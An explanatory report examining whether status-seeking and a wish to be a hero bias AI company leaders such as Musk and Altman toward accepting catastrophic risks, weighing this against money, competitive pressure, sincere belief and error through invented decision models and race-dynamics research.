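# Status-Seeking and the Wish to Be a Hero Among AI Leaders: Effects on Risky Decisions

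## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Several leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could be catastrophic for humanity, and have gone on to found or run companies that build it. One proposed explanation is that they compete for status and see themselves as the person who will save the world, and that this biases their judgement of risks that other people would bear. This is a claim about motives, which nobody can observe, and at least four other explanations fit the same conduct.

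Elon Musk is the best-known case. In October 2014, he warned at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could pose the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). Little more than a year later, he was co-chair of a new AI laboratory, OpenAI. He left its board in 2018 and launched a second AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Pastis recounts this sequence alongside his earlier warning (2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*).

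Sam Altman, the other co-chair, had been just as blunt in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, six months before OpenAI opened, he told an interviewer that AI would probably bring about the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports this remark and Altman's view that the US government should spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research.

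The warnings continued after the companies had grown large. In May 2023 Altman and the heads of two rival laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of those rivals, Anthropic, has since published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how its AI models should behave. In it, the company calls its position of developing a technology it considers potentially dangerous "peculiar", denies that this is a contradiction, and describes its choice as "a calculated bet".

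### The people and the companies

This report refers often to seven people and five companies. OpenAI (2015) named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer in its founding announcement of 11 December 2015. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2010. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021. Musk's xAI was founded in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which he co-founded as Facebook in 2004. Each company is, or contains, a *frontier lab*, a developer of the most capable AI models.

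### The terms

*Status* here means a person's standing in the eyes of others, whether gained through respect or intimidation. A colleague whose advice everyone wants has status, and so does one whom nobody dares to interrupt.

Some psychologists would exclude dominance, meaning rank gained through fear, from the definition of status. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people grant to someone who seems able to help them reach their own goals. The wider definition, which includes dominance, follows another line of research. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* summarises that research, which treats prestige and dominance as two largely independent and effective ways to gain rank. The wider definition suits this subject because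 the head of a large company can use either. However, a finding about the wish for respect may not hold for the wish to be feared, and many studies do not say which they measured. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* makes this criticism of brain imaging research, where nearly all the experiments look at a person's position in a hierarchy and hardly any look at freely given deference.

*Status-seeking* is acting, knowingly or not, to gain or keep status, especially relative to rivals. An everyday example, from the study *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, is shaming an opponent in an argument to gain status over them. *Hero-motivation* is wanting to be the person who brings about a great good or averts a disaster, beyond wanting the outcome itself. A man who runs to help a struggling swimmer and feels a little disappointed when the lifeguard gets there first has some of this motivation.

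Two further terms describe what such wishes might do to a person's thinking. *Motivated reasoning* is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, while believing that one is following the evidence. For example, a buyer who loves a house reads the surveyor's page on damp and decides that all old houses have a little. A conclusion reached this way can still be true. *Self-deception* is coming to hold a convenient false belief sincerely. A driver who has had four drinks and feels fit to drive is not lying when he tells his friends so.

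An *external risk* is a possible harm from a decision that would fall mostly on people who did not make it. Someone who burns leaves in a dry wind imposes one on every house downwind. Nearly all of the harm from human extinction would be external, even though the AI leaders would die too, because each of them is one person among about eight billion.

The claim has two parts. The first is that a leader wants status or wants to be a hero. The second is that this wish changes the leader's estimate of an external risk, or how much of that risk the leader will accept. Evidence for the first part is not evidence for the second, since a surgeon, for example, can want to be famous and still judge correctly when to operate.

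### Five explanations of one decision

Pastis placed the launch of xAI in a bad stretch for Musk, who had admitted to overpaying for Twitter by about $20 billion and had watched first ChatGPT and then Zuckerberg's new app Threads break records for speed of adoption. Two months before the launch, Musk had called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off. The launch could easily be read as his attempt to regain his standing, which would be the explanation from *status or hero bias*.

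Musk gave a different account. According to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*, he suggested that an AI guided by its own curiosity would be safer than one programmed with morality. He had also said that Google's Larry Page was "cavalier" about the technology and that Microsoft might have more control over OpenAI than OpenAI's leaders realised. If he believed all this on good grounds, a new laboratory was a reasonable response, and the explanation is *sincere and well-reasoned belief*. In 2015 he had given a different reason. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse was to put AI into as many hands as possible. Critics will take the change as a sign that he made the decision first and justified it afterwards, while defenders will say that he saw his first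 plan go wrong and made another.

Anthropic relies on a similar belief, the *replacement argument*, which holds that one should build a dangerous technology because someone less careful would otherwise build it. In Business Today's (2026) summary, the company holds that powerful AI is coming no matter which firm abstains, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a practical argument that many of the worst problems may appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need to work on such systems.

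Money is a third explanation. In *Anthropic*, a note on that essay, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the essay doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain by going faster. The sums have grown since. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) were all planning to go public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

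Another explanation is *competitive pressure*, in which case it may hardly matter who the leader is. Anyone in the post would make the same decisions, because a chief executive who holds back loses staff, customers and investors to one who does not, and then loses the post. Anthropic's 2023 essay warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. Competitive pressure explains well why a chief executive keeps going, but it explains much less well why somebody founds a company, since a founder has no post to lose before the company exists.

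The remaining possibility is *ordinary error*. Forecasting a technology that does not yet exist is hard, and a person can get it wrong without any particular motive. In his 2015 post, Altman admitted that the timing was hard to predict and could not choose between ten years and a hundred.

The timing of xAI's launch does not show which of the five explanations is right, because the launch followed the success of ChatGPT, which is consistent with all of them. ChatGPT lowered Musk's standing, made the danger look closer, showed that there was money to be made, set off a race and gave everybody a lot of new and confusing information. To tell the explanations apart, we need observations that would differ depending on which one is right, such as the following.

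| Explanation | Would favour it over the others | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Status or hero bias | The leader's estimate of the danger falls when a rival pulls ahead, with no technical news and no change in the money at stake | He hands control or credit to a more careful rival |
| Sincere, well-reasoned belief | He names in advance what would make him stop, and stops when it happens | The reasons change and the decision never does |
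| Money | His choices follow his own financial stake and shift when it shifts | Leaders with no stake choose the same |
| Competitive pressure | Successors of very different character make the same choice, and all of them slow down once a rule binds everyone | A company holds back at no great loss, or its leader fights a rule that would bind his rivals too |
| Ordinary error | Mistakes run in both directions and shrink as information improves | Mistakes keep favouring what the leader already wanted to do |

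A real decision can have several of these causes at once, so the useful question is usually how much each contributed. Some pairs, such as status and money, are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Anderson and colleagues point out that income brings a person status only if he has more of it than the people around him, and that a rich man gains no standing from his money among the similarly rich. If that holds for billionaires, another billion should matter to them mainly when it moves them past a particular rival, and then it is hard to tell whether they want the money or the rank.

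Status bias and sincere belief are even harder to tell apart, because a self-deceived leader is sincere too. Distinguishing them requires evidence of how he came to hold the belief. Commitments made beforehand help, because outsiders can compare them with what the company later does. In 2023, for example, Anthropic wrote that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and that if the evidence turned bad enough, its efforts might shift towards "halting AI progress in the meantime".

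Political scientists who study partisan belief face the same obstacle. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) observe that rational and motivated learning often look alike. Two people can read the same report and end up further apart simply because they trust its source to different degrees. Little and Nunnari get around this by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Under the rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, so the order in which the evidence arrives doesn't affect the result. Suppose a leader puts the odds that a system is safe at 4 to 1. An internal test gives a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe, so the odds rise to 8 to 1. An outside critic then finds a fault that is four times as likely if the system is dangerous, and the odds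 fall to 2 to 1. If the critic had come first, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 1 and then risen to the same 2 to 1. But if the good test leads to a public launch, and the launch gives the leader a reason to dismiss the critic, the order does matter, and the gap between the two final figures is a sign of a motive. Little and Nunnari looked for such gaps by randomly varying which party's real endorsements of ballot measures participants saw, and when they saw them.

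### Whether a status explanation can fail

The main objection to explaining AI leaders' decisions by status-seeking is that the explanation can fit any behavior. Starting an AI company can be read as a wish for glory, and refusing to start one as a wish to be admired for restraint. A founder who takes no salary can be said to want moral prestige, and one who takes a huge salary to be measuring his success against others'. If he admits that he enjoys the fame, this is taken as a confession, and if he denies it, as self-deception. Because the explanation fits every possible outcome, it gives no reason to expect one over another.

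The objection is fair, and it applies to much of the talk about AI leaders' egos. Some status explanations may still be testable, but a usable one has to say more than "he did it for status" and meet three requirements.

An explanation based on status-seeking should make predictions in advance. The forum essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* applies this test to a related theory, that people reason in self-serving ways because doing so helped our ancestors negotiate with one another. In its example, people often invent excuses when an apology would plainly leave them better off with everyone present. One can always make up a reason why the excuse was socially useful, but nobody would have predicted it from the theory. Interpretations of the xAI launch have the same weakness because they were made after the event. Anderson and colleagues did better by defining status, listing the conditions that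 any fundamental motive must meet, and drawing nine hypotheses from them before turning to the studies. When studies find that money and power do little to predict happiness, for example, they can credibly reply that those studies did not measure status, but only because they had defined it first. For AI leaders, the nearest equivalent is a record made before anyone knew how things would turn out, such as the emails and diary entries that lawyers produced at the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI.

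A status explanation also needs a comparison group. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status is common to people of different cultures, ages and personalities. If they are right, that desire cannot by itself explain why Altman started an AI company and some equally worried computer scientist did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, listed as university professors, signed the same Center for AI Safety statement on AI risk as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Something other than a belief in the danger and an ordinary wish for esteem separates the signatories who run frontier labs from those who do not. It might be an unusually strong wish for status, or a situation in which building AI brings unusually high status. It might equally be a different view of whether building AI helps.

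The best test would compare people whose motives an experimenter had changed at random. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree this is needed, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly, even for party politics, where participants are plentiful. No one can randomly assign a rival to the head of an AI company, so evidence about these leaders will always be weaker than evidence about laboratory volunteers, though the volunteers are not deciding anything of comparable importance.

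Lastly, the person making the claim must accept that some result would count against it. Suppose the heads of AI companies privately estimated the chance of disaster before and after a competitor's release, and safety researchers with the same technical information but no company to lead did the same. If both groups' estimates changed in the same way, the status explanation would fail for that episode, even if the leaders were vain. If only the leaders' estimates fell, status could still explain the change, but so could money or competitive pressure. The next comparison would then have to be with leaders who own no shares or who face no close competitor.

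## How status and a hero's self-image could bias one person's decision

Wei Dai's essay *Managing risks while trying to do good* (2024) explains how wanting status can lead people who sincerely mean well to misjudge risks. Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, addressed it to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought the usual explanations for the harm caused by people trying to do good, that power corrupts and that power-seekers use altruism as an excuse, did not account for all of it.

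He starts from the premise that almost everybody wants status, including altruists. Other people often grant it to them for trying to do good, before the results are in. For example, newspapers may praise the founder of an AI safety laboratory on the day it opens, ten years before anybody can tell whether it made the world safer. He sees no good alternative, because altruists need early encouragement to keep going and early influence to get anything done. But this means that people gain by appearing to do good as well as by doing it. These aims conflict when the work risks grave harm, because fully admitting the risk often means admitting that the work does less good, on average, than it seems to. So people have a reason to hide the risk or play it down, to others and perhaps to themselves.

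The essay contains no cases. Wei Dai wrote that readers could probably all think of some, and he explained in a comment that he had drafted an example of somebody deflecting a question about risk and then deleted it, partly to protect his relationship with that person. So the essay gives a reason to expect the behaviour, and the evidence that it happens has to come from elsewhere. One commenter offered an innocent reason for the same behaviour. Time spent on risks is time not spent acting, so a person with good grounds for thinking his project safe is right to press on. (The commenter doubted that many projects of this kind deserve such confidence.)

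Wei Dai has also remarked that talking about status generally lowers one's own, which would explain why hardly anyone admits to the motive. That may be true, but it is convenient for the theory, because it means a leader's silence about status is not evidence for or against the motive.

### Wanting the good outcome and wanting to cause it

The altruist in that argument wants admiration, but a person who wants to be the one who does the saving could go wrong in a similar way without an audience. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines that wish. It defines pure benevolence as preferring one state of affairs to another whenever it is better, and because it is better. In one of its cases, two passers-by, Abdullah and Jacinta, notice a child struggling in a pond. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed, but Jacinta jumps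 in before he can because she wants to be the rescuer herself.

To take hypothetical numbers, if Abdullah would save the child 95 times in 100 and Jacinta 85 times, her jumping in instead of him would add ten percentage points to the child's risk of death for the sake of her own satisfaction.

Greaves and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "making a difference". One is a person's direct causal impact, which in Jacinta's case is a life saved. The other is how much better things turn out than if the person had done nothing, and by that measure Jacinta made things worse, because Abdullah was there. A founder who asks only how much good his own laboratory does is measuring direct impact, as Jacinta does. He needs to compare the world with his laboratory to the world without it. The world with it may be better, and the replacement argument is the claim that it is.

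The philosophers suspect that people like Jacinta want their own lives to mean something. They find this wish understandable, but doubt that it makes sense in someone who hopes to find that meaning in benevolence, because the benevolent choice was to stand back.

The next case from Greaves and colleagues bears on a puzzle about AI leaders. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is severe, his help will save six more people, but 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two more, and one will still die. Jon hopes that it is severe, because then he gets to save more lives. Greaves and colleagues trace this hope to "some notion of personal moral glory", but they point out that it cannot make him act wrongly, since he does not control the size of the landslide.

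The wish to be a hero could affect what an AI leader believes. Somebody who wants to be a rescuer has a motive for thinking that people need rescuing. Such a leader would tend to overestimate the danger of AI in other hands and underestimate the danger of his own project. If so, he would warn the public and go on building. Wei Dai's argument doesn't easily explain the warnings, because on its own it implies that leaders will keep quiet about the danger, and several of them signed a public statement about extinction.

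A founder who really is more careful than his rivals would hold the same two views. A leader would show evidence of bias if he rated his own models as safer than outsiders did on the same test results, but agreed with those outsiders about his rivals' models.

### How a wish becomes a belief

Jacinta would probably decide that she was the stronger swimmer rather than admit to herself that she wanted to make the rescue even though the child was safer with Abdullah. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how people do this in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, may combine these into a new theory, and accept the conclusion if they find enough support. For example, people who want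 to believe that they will do well academically may remember more of their successes than their failures and then work out why their personality suits them to study. This feels like honest thinking because they don't notice that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different conclusion.

Kunda also argued that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. An engineer who wants a bridge to open on time will struggle to convince himself that a beam can carry twice the load at which it broke in testing. Nobody has a test like that for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. An AI leader can find respectable arguments for a wide range of risk estimates, and so has much more room to believe the one they want to be true.

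Little and Nunnari found it difficult to tell motivated from unmotivated reasoning in partisan belief. Critics raised the same problem against all the experiments of this sort in the 1970s, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists it among three open questions in the field.

Hutmacher and colleagues also ask which wishes bias reasoning. Kunda allowed for any wish about the outcome, but they lean towards the view that bias depends mostly on how central a belief is to a person's identity. A coffee drinker may resist news that coffee is unhealthy more because being a coffee drinker is part of his identity than because he would miss the taste. They concede that similar biases have turned up in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self. But if identity is the main trigger, a founder who thinks of himself as the person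 who will make AI safe should misjudge the danger more than an investor with the same amount of money at stake, and comparing the two would be one way to tell the wish to be a hero from greed.

Kunda explained how people talk themselves into things. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) develop Trivers's earlier theory of why they do, and argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A conscious liar may give himself away, and lying takes mental effort. A person who believes his own story avoids both problems, and others may punish him less than a liar if they find out it was false. He can also show more confidence than the facts warrant, which brings social advantages.

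The head of an AI company has to persuade investors, recruits and governments that he can handle a technology he calls dangerous, and he will do this better if he has convinced himself. On this theory, the bias should grow with the need to persuade. A leader who has just raised ten years of funding and has nobody to win over should see the risks more clearly than he did while he was raising it. Kunda's account does not predict this, because in her view a private wish is enough to cause the bias.

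The theory has some support, including an experiment on paid persuasion that von Hippel describes in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. Scientific American also reports that Cameron Anderson, who led the 2015 review of the desire for status, found that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher status. This shows that overconfidence can benefit people, but leaves open whether they become overconfident because of those benefits.

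The psychologist Albert Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, objected that people cannot make themselves believe something they know is false. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the mind is divided, so a person can hold one attitude consciously and another unconsciously. Bandura instead distinguished self-deception, which he defined as avoiding unwelcome information, from self-bias, which he defined as distorting the information one finds. This distinction is useful for studying companies, whoever is right about the mind. If a leader never orders a dangerous-capability test, outsiders can look for the gap in the records, but they will find it much harder to detect that a leader ordered the test and was too reassured by the result.

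### A worked example

Status could therefore make the leader accept a risk that he sees correctly, or it could make him misjudge the risk. The following example is invented.

Ruth and Martin each run an AI company, and each has to decide whether to launch a powerful system. Success would benefit the world by 1 unit, and a catastrophe would harm it by 10 units. The true chance of catastrophe is 10% in both cases. The expected value of launching is therefore 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so neither should launch.

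Ruth knows that the risk is 10%. But she values the fame and the feeling of having done something great at 0.2, and she gets both by launching, whatever happens afterwards. Her own total is −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1, so she launches.

Martin leaves private reward out of his calculation, but he has talked himself into believing that the risk is 9%. His calculation gives 0.91 − 0.90 = +0.01, so he also launches, sincerely believing that it is the right thing to do for everyone.

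Now suppose that a third leader, Irene, has both faults. The table gives each leader's total after various corrections.

| Correction | Ruth (private reward) | Martin (shaded estimate) | Irene (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10, launches | +0.01, launches | +0.21, launches |
| Take away the private reward | −0.10, stops | +0.01, launches | +0.01, launches |
| Correct the estimate to 10% | +0.10, launches | −0.10, stops | +0.10, launches |
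| Do both | −0.10, stops | −0.10, stops | −0.10, stops |

Better information would not help Ruth, who already has the right number. She needs different incentives, or someone else has to make the decision. Martin needs another person's estimate, which the risk officers Wei Dai proposes might provide. Taking away his fame after he has formed his belief will not change his mind. Irene's case is harder because she has both faults. A reformer could remove either one completely, see no change in her decision, and wrongly conclude that the fault had never mattered.

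Correcting Martin's estimate may also take more than giving him the facts. Hutmacher and colleagues report that information often has only a limited effect when the belief it challenges stems from a person's identity or worldview. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully because they expected to justify their judgements to others. In one, Philip Tetlock asked volunteers to judge guilt in a simulated murder trial, and those who expected to defend their verdict gave less undue weight to whatever they had read first. In this line of work, telling people they would have to justify their judgements helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence. So Martin should know before the test results arrive that he will have to defend his reading of them. Unlike Martin, though, the people in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer over another, and Kunda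 noted that the research did not cover people who want both to be right and to reach a particular conclusion.

Small biases like these change a decision only when it is close. Launching breaks even at a risk of one in eleven, or about 9.1%, so Martin had to shift his estimate by only one percentage point. If the true risk were 30%, the expected value would be −2.3. To favor launching, Martin would then have to cut his estimate by more than two-thirds, and Ruth would need a private reward worth more than twice what success is worth to the world.

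Ruth's 0.2 is also larger than it looks, because it equals a fifth of the value of success to everyone on Earth. To give her own satisfaction that much weight against the fate of billions, she must either be extraordinarily selfish or feel that the deaths of billions are not much worse than the deaths of thousands, which is fairly common. Martin's mistake requires neither failing, and in a decision on this scale it seems easier for a decent person to make.

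### What pulls the other way

Leaders can also gain status by holding back, whereas the argument so far covers only the status they gain by going ahead. Surgeons can admire a colleague who declines a hopeless operation, and a leader might earn the same respect for shelving a dangerous product. If Ruth could expect more than 0.1 in status for stopping, her reward of 0.2 for launching would no longer be enough to make her launch.

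Whether she can expect it depends on her audience. Another commenter on Wei Dai's essay pointed out that people rarely invite public criticism of their own projects, so when somebody does, others conclude that the project is unusually risky rather than unusually well tested. The commenter had come to regret asking for criticism in public and thought that many others had too. If everybody published their risks, doing so would no longer make a project look unusually risky. Until then, the first leader to do it will make her project seem riskier than those of leaders who don't.

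Fear of disgrace also pulls towards caution. Most people would hate to go down in history as the person who caused a disaster. But Ruth would be disgraced only if the catastrophe happened, which has a 10% chance, so she gives the disgrace only a tenth of its full weight. The disgrace itself would have to weigh more than 1 in her mind, five times as much as the reward for launching, to stop her.

Martin's margin is so thin that even a little fear of disgrace, with a weight above about 0.11, would stop him. But that fear also gives him a further motive to think the risk is small, so a penalty meant to make him careful could make him more optimistic instead. If he lowers his estimate by one more point, to 8%, his sum rises to 0.92 − 0.80 = +0.12, and the disgrace would have to weigh more than 1.5 to stop him.

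Even the wish to be a hero does not always lead people to gamble. Greaves and colleagues show that people who dislike the risk of having made no difference will tend to choose safe projects, sometimes when another project would be better for the world. In a version of one of their examples, a coin toss affects how well the world does. If you do nothing, the world scores 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Plan A adds 10 either way, for a score of 20 or 10. Plan B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, for a score of 10 or 21. Both plans give the world an even chance of scoring 10, but the other possible score is 21 under B and 20 under A, so B is better for the world. B also leaves you with an even chance of having achieved nothing, and if you dislike that risk enough, you will choose A.

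The philosophers had in mind donors who give to global health charities even though they believe that preventing extinction does more good in expectation. In AI, the same aversion would lead a person towards modest safety research with a dependable result, and away from founding a company that might do enormous good or none. So the hero explanation requires a further assumption, that AI founders would be satisfied only by a decisive contribution and not by a small, certain one. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

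Which pull is stronger probably depends on the kind of harm. Fear of disgrace restrains a leader most when a failure would come soon, be public, and be clearly his responsibility. It restrains him less when the harm is years away or when several companies have built similar systems, since each can blame the others. It gives almost no restraint against extinction, because no one would be left to remember who caused it. The leader would still have his own life and his family's to lose, but his reputation would no longer give him a reason to be careful. A leader who thinks mainly about status is therefore likely to worry a good deal about a chatbot that insults customers and far too little about a small chance of killing everyone.

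## What happens when several leaders each believe they must act

Ruth, Martin and Irene each decided as though nobody else could launch a similar system. Real AI leaders have rivals, and the replacement argument starts from that fact. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wrote that pushing AI forward too fast could cause a catastrophe, but going too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and later joined Anthropic.

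A leader can accept this argument without vanity. She may agree that her launch would do harm but go ahead because she expects somebody else's launch to do more harm.

### The numbers behind the argument

This example uses the same invented payoffs as before, 1 for success and −10 for catastrophe. Nora runs an AI company and wants no fame. She has correctly estimated that her system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so launching it is worth −0.1. Her only rival, Viktor, is less careful, and his system carries a 15% risk, so launching it would be worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65.

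Suppose that whoever builds first prevents the other from building, and that Viktor will build with probability *q* if Nora does not. The expected value for the world is −0.1 if Nora builds and −0.65*q* if she abstains, so building is better when *q* exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. (It is a coincidence that Viktor's risk is also 15%.) Even a one-in-six chance that Viktor will build is enough to make building the better choice, which is why so many people find the argument persuasive.

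The result changes quickly if Nora's system is less safe than she thinks.

| Nora's true risk | Value of her launch | Building beats abstaining when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | 15% |
| 12% | −0.32 | 49% |
| 14% | −0.54 | 83% |
| 15% | −0.65 | 100%, so never |

If Nora is no safer than Viktor, and there is any chance that he would hold back, her building the system never helps. Her case for building it therefore depends on the belief that she is safer. That belief is flattering and hard to check before anyone has built the system, so a leader who wants to hold it will usually find reasons to.

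Viktor may well hold the same belief. Suppose he puts his own risk at 10% and Nora's at 15%. He does the same calculation and also decides to build, and at least one of them is wrong. If both systems really carry a 15% risk, the winner's launch is worth −0.65 to the world, whereas the world would have lost nothing if both had abstained. Each can also point to the other's preparations as proof that *q* is high.

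The calculation also assumes that Nora's launch stops Viktor's. If he instead builds whether or not she does, and the two systems fail independently, the world escapes catastrophe with a probability of 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Counting the benefit of success once gives an expected value of 0.765 − 2.35 = −1.585, much worse than the −0.65 if Viktor launches alone. Counting it twice, because the world would have two working systems, gives −0.82, which is still worse. Nora should enter only if her chance of stopping him is above 63% when the benefit is counted once, or 24% when it is counted twice.

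So far, new AI laboratories have not stopped the older ones. DeepMind carried on after OpenAI opened, and OpenAI carried on after some of its leaders left to found Anthropic. Anyone who defends founding OpenAI or Anthropic needs to point to some benefit other than developing advanced AI first.

### The case for a careful laboratory

In 2023, Karnofsky described several such benefits that could come from a laboratory that was at least moderately competitive and much more worried about safety than its peers. It could earn money and spend it on safety research. It could develop good practices in security and governance, which other companies would find much easier to copy than to invent. Its staff could gain experience and credibility that they could take into government or other companies. He thought it could do all this while hardly speeding up AI, provided it released nothing more advanced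 than its competitors already had. If it were several months ahead, it could use the time to have its AI systems do safety research and look for evidence of danger.

He also answered the charge that people who help such a laboratory become part of the problem. He agreed that a world in which many people do this seems worse than one in which hardly anyone does. But he thought careful people could not create the better world by staying out. Most of those pushing AI forward, he argued, don't believe in the risk to humanity's existence or don't care about it, so they will not stop just because worried people do. In the example, this means *q* is close to 1 whatever Nora does.

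Karnofsky's reservations are nearly as strong as his case. He called helping AI laboratories the trickiest option on his list, with the greatest downside. He wrote that laboratories can do practically unlimited harm, and that outsiders struggle to get any reliable sign that a laboratory's leaders won't do it. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a leader can always argue that the company must move fast and raise money now to stay relevant and do good later. Karnofsky saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a leader who argues this. He disclosed that his wife was president and co-founder of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

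In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin how he thought rivals would react if the company dropped out: "This is awesome! Now we have a better chance of winning". He thought they would also find it easier to recruit. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists three ways he thinks a frontier company can reduce risk: developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do.

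These benefits would have to be large if the careful laboratory also launches risky systems. If Nora enters without stopping Viktor, her example has to lower his risk enough to restore the 85% chance of avoiding disaster that the world would have had without her (again counting the benefit once). If her own risk is 10%, she would have to inspire Viktor to cut his from 15% to under 6%. If hers is 1%, he would only have to cut his to about 14%. So Karnofsky's case is much stronger for a laboratory that holds back its own systems than for one that launches whatever its rivals launch.

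One critic doubted that a laboratory could hold back for long, because it needs investors and talented staff, who are hard to attract if it calls too loudly for the industry to slow down. It may therefore give up some of its principles and end up working against the slowdown its founders once wanted.

### An argument that can justify anything

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to arguments like this one. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, he asks how easily people can misuse a style of thinking to defend what they had already decided for other reasons. He compares this to falsifiability in science: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". One argument he criticizes is what he calls inevitabilism, the claim that something will happen anyway. Altman made the same claim in a 2015 email to Musk about starting an AI laboratory.

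The replacement argument does badly on Buterin's test because almost nothing that happens would count against it. Leaders can use it to justify hurrying whether they are behind a careless rival or ahead of one. They can dismiss a safety plan the rival publishes as public relations, and if the rival publishes nothing, they can take that as confirmation of carelessness.

An argument that is easy to abuse may still be correct. Viktor may really be about to build. Karnofsky at least asked readers to weigh his case on its merits, and he set out the reasons against it. A leader could do more to guard against abuse by writing down beforehand how likely she thinks the rival is to build, how much safer she thinks her own system is, and who else agrees.

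Buterin recommends holding firm moral rules that override clever reasoning and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up frontier progress towards fully autonomous AI. If Karnofsky is right, following this advice keeps careful people out of the companies where their care would matter most.

### Whether the rival would really press ahead

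So far *q* has been fixed for Viktor, but what he does may depend on what Nora does. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI developers to slow down together. Shortly afterward, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down together without a government forcing them.

In the model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a full stop to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk stays the same or rises as the gap between capability and safety knowledge widens.

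Both firms race if the risk is low enough, but racing cannot last when the risk is high enough, because each firm would rather pause than lose everything. At levels of risk in between, the firms may either race or hold back. When they hold back, the firm that is behind still presses ahead, as the replacement argument predicts, but a leader that has paused can wait for it to catch up. Once level, the two pause together until safety knowledge has advanced enough. If they have already gone too far beyond that knowledge, they race instead. Neither firm has to care about the public to show this restraint, though Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they did.

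The firms in this model know how great the danger is, whereas AI leaders have to estimate it. A leader who has talked himself into a low estimate will race even if the true risk makes racing irrational. Status bias could therefore lead leaders to race when self-interest alone would have favored restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result for a winner-take-all race. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so fear of it gives neither a reason to let the other go first, and both race however large the catastrophe would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that government officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Whether fear of catastrophe restrains a race therefore depends largely on whether coming second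 in AI means earning less or losing everything.

With these invented numbers, if both systems carry a 15% risk and Viktor is certain to build, the expected value for the world is −0.65 whoever launches. Nora's choice then doesn't affect anyone's safety, so even a faint wish for the glory of being first could be enough to make her build.

### The most optimistic person decides

People can launch harmful projects too often even if none of them wants glory or thinks himself safer than the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each honestly estimates its value with some random error. The step happens if just one person overestimates its value by enough, so the group acts on its highest estimate rather than its average.

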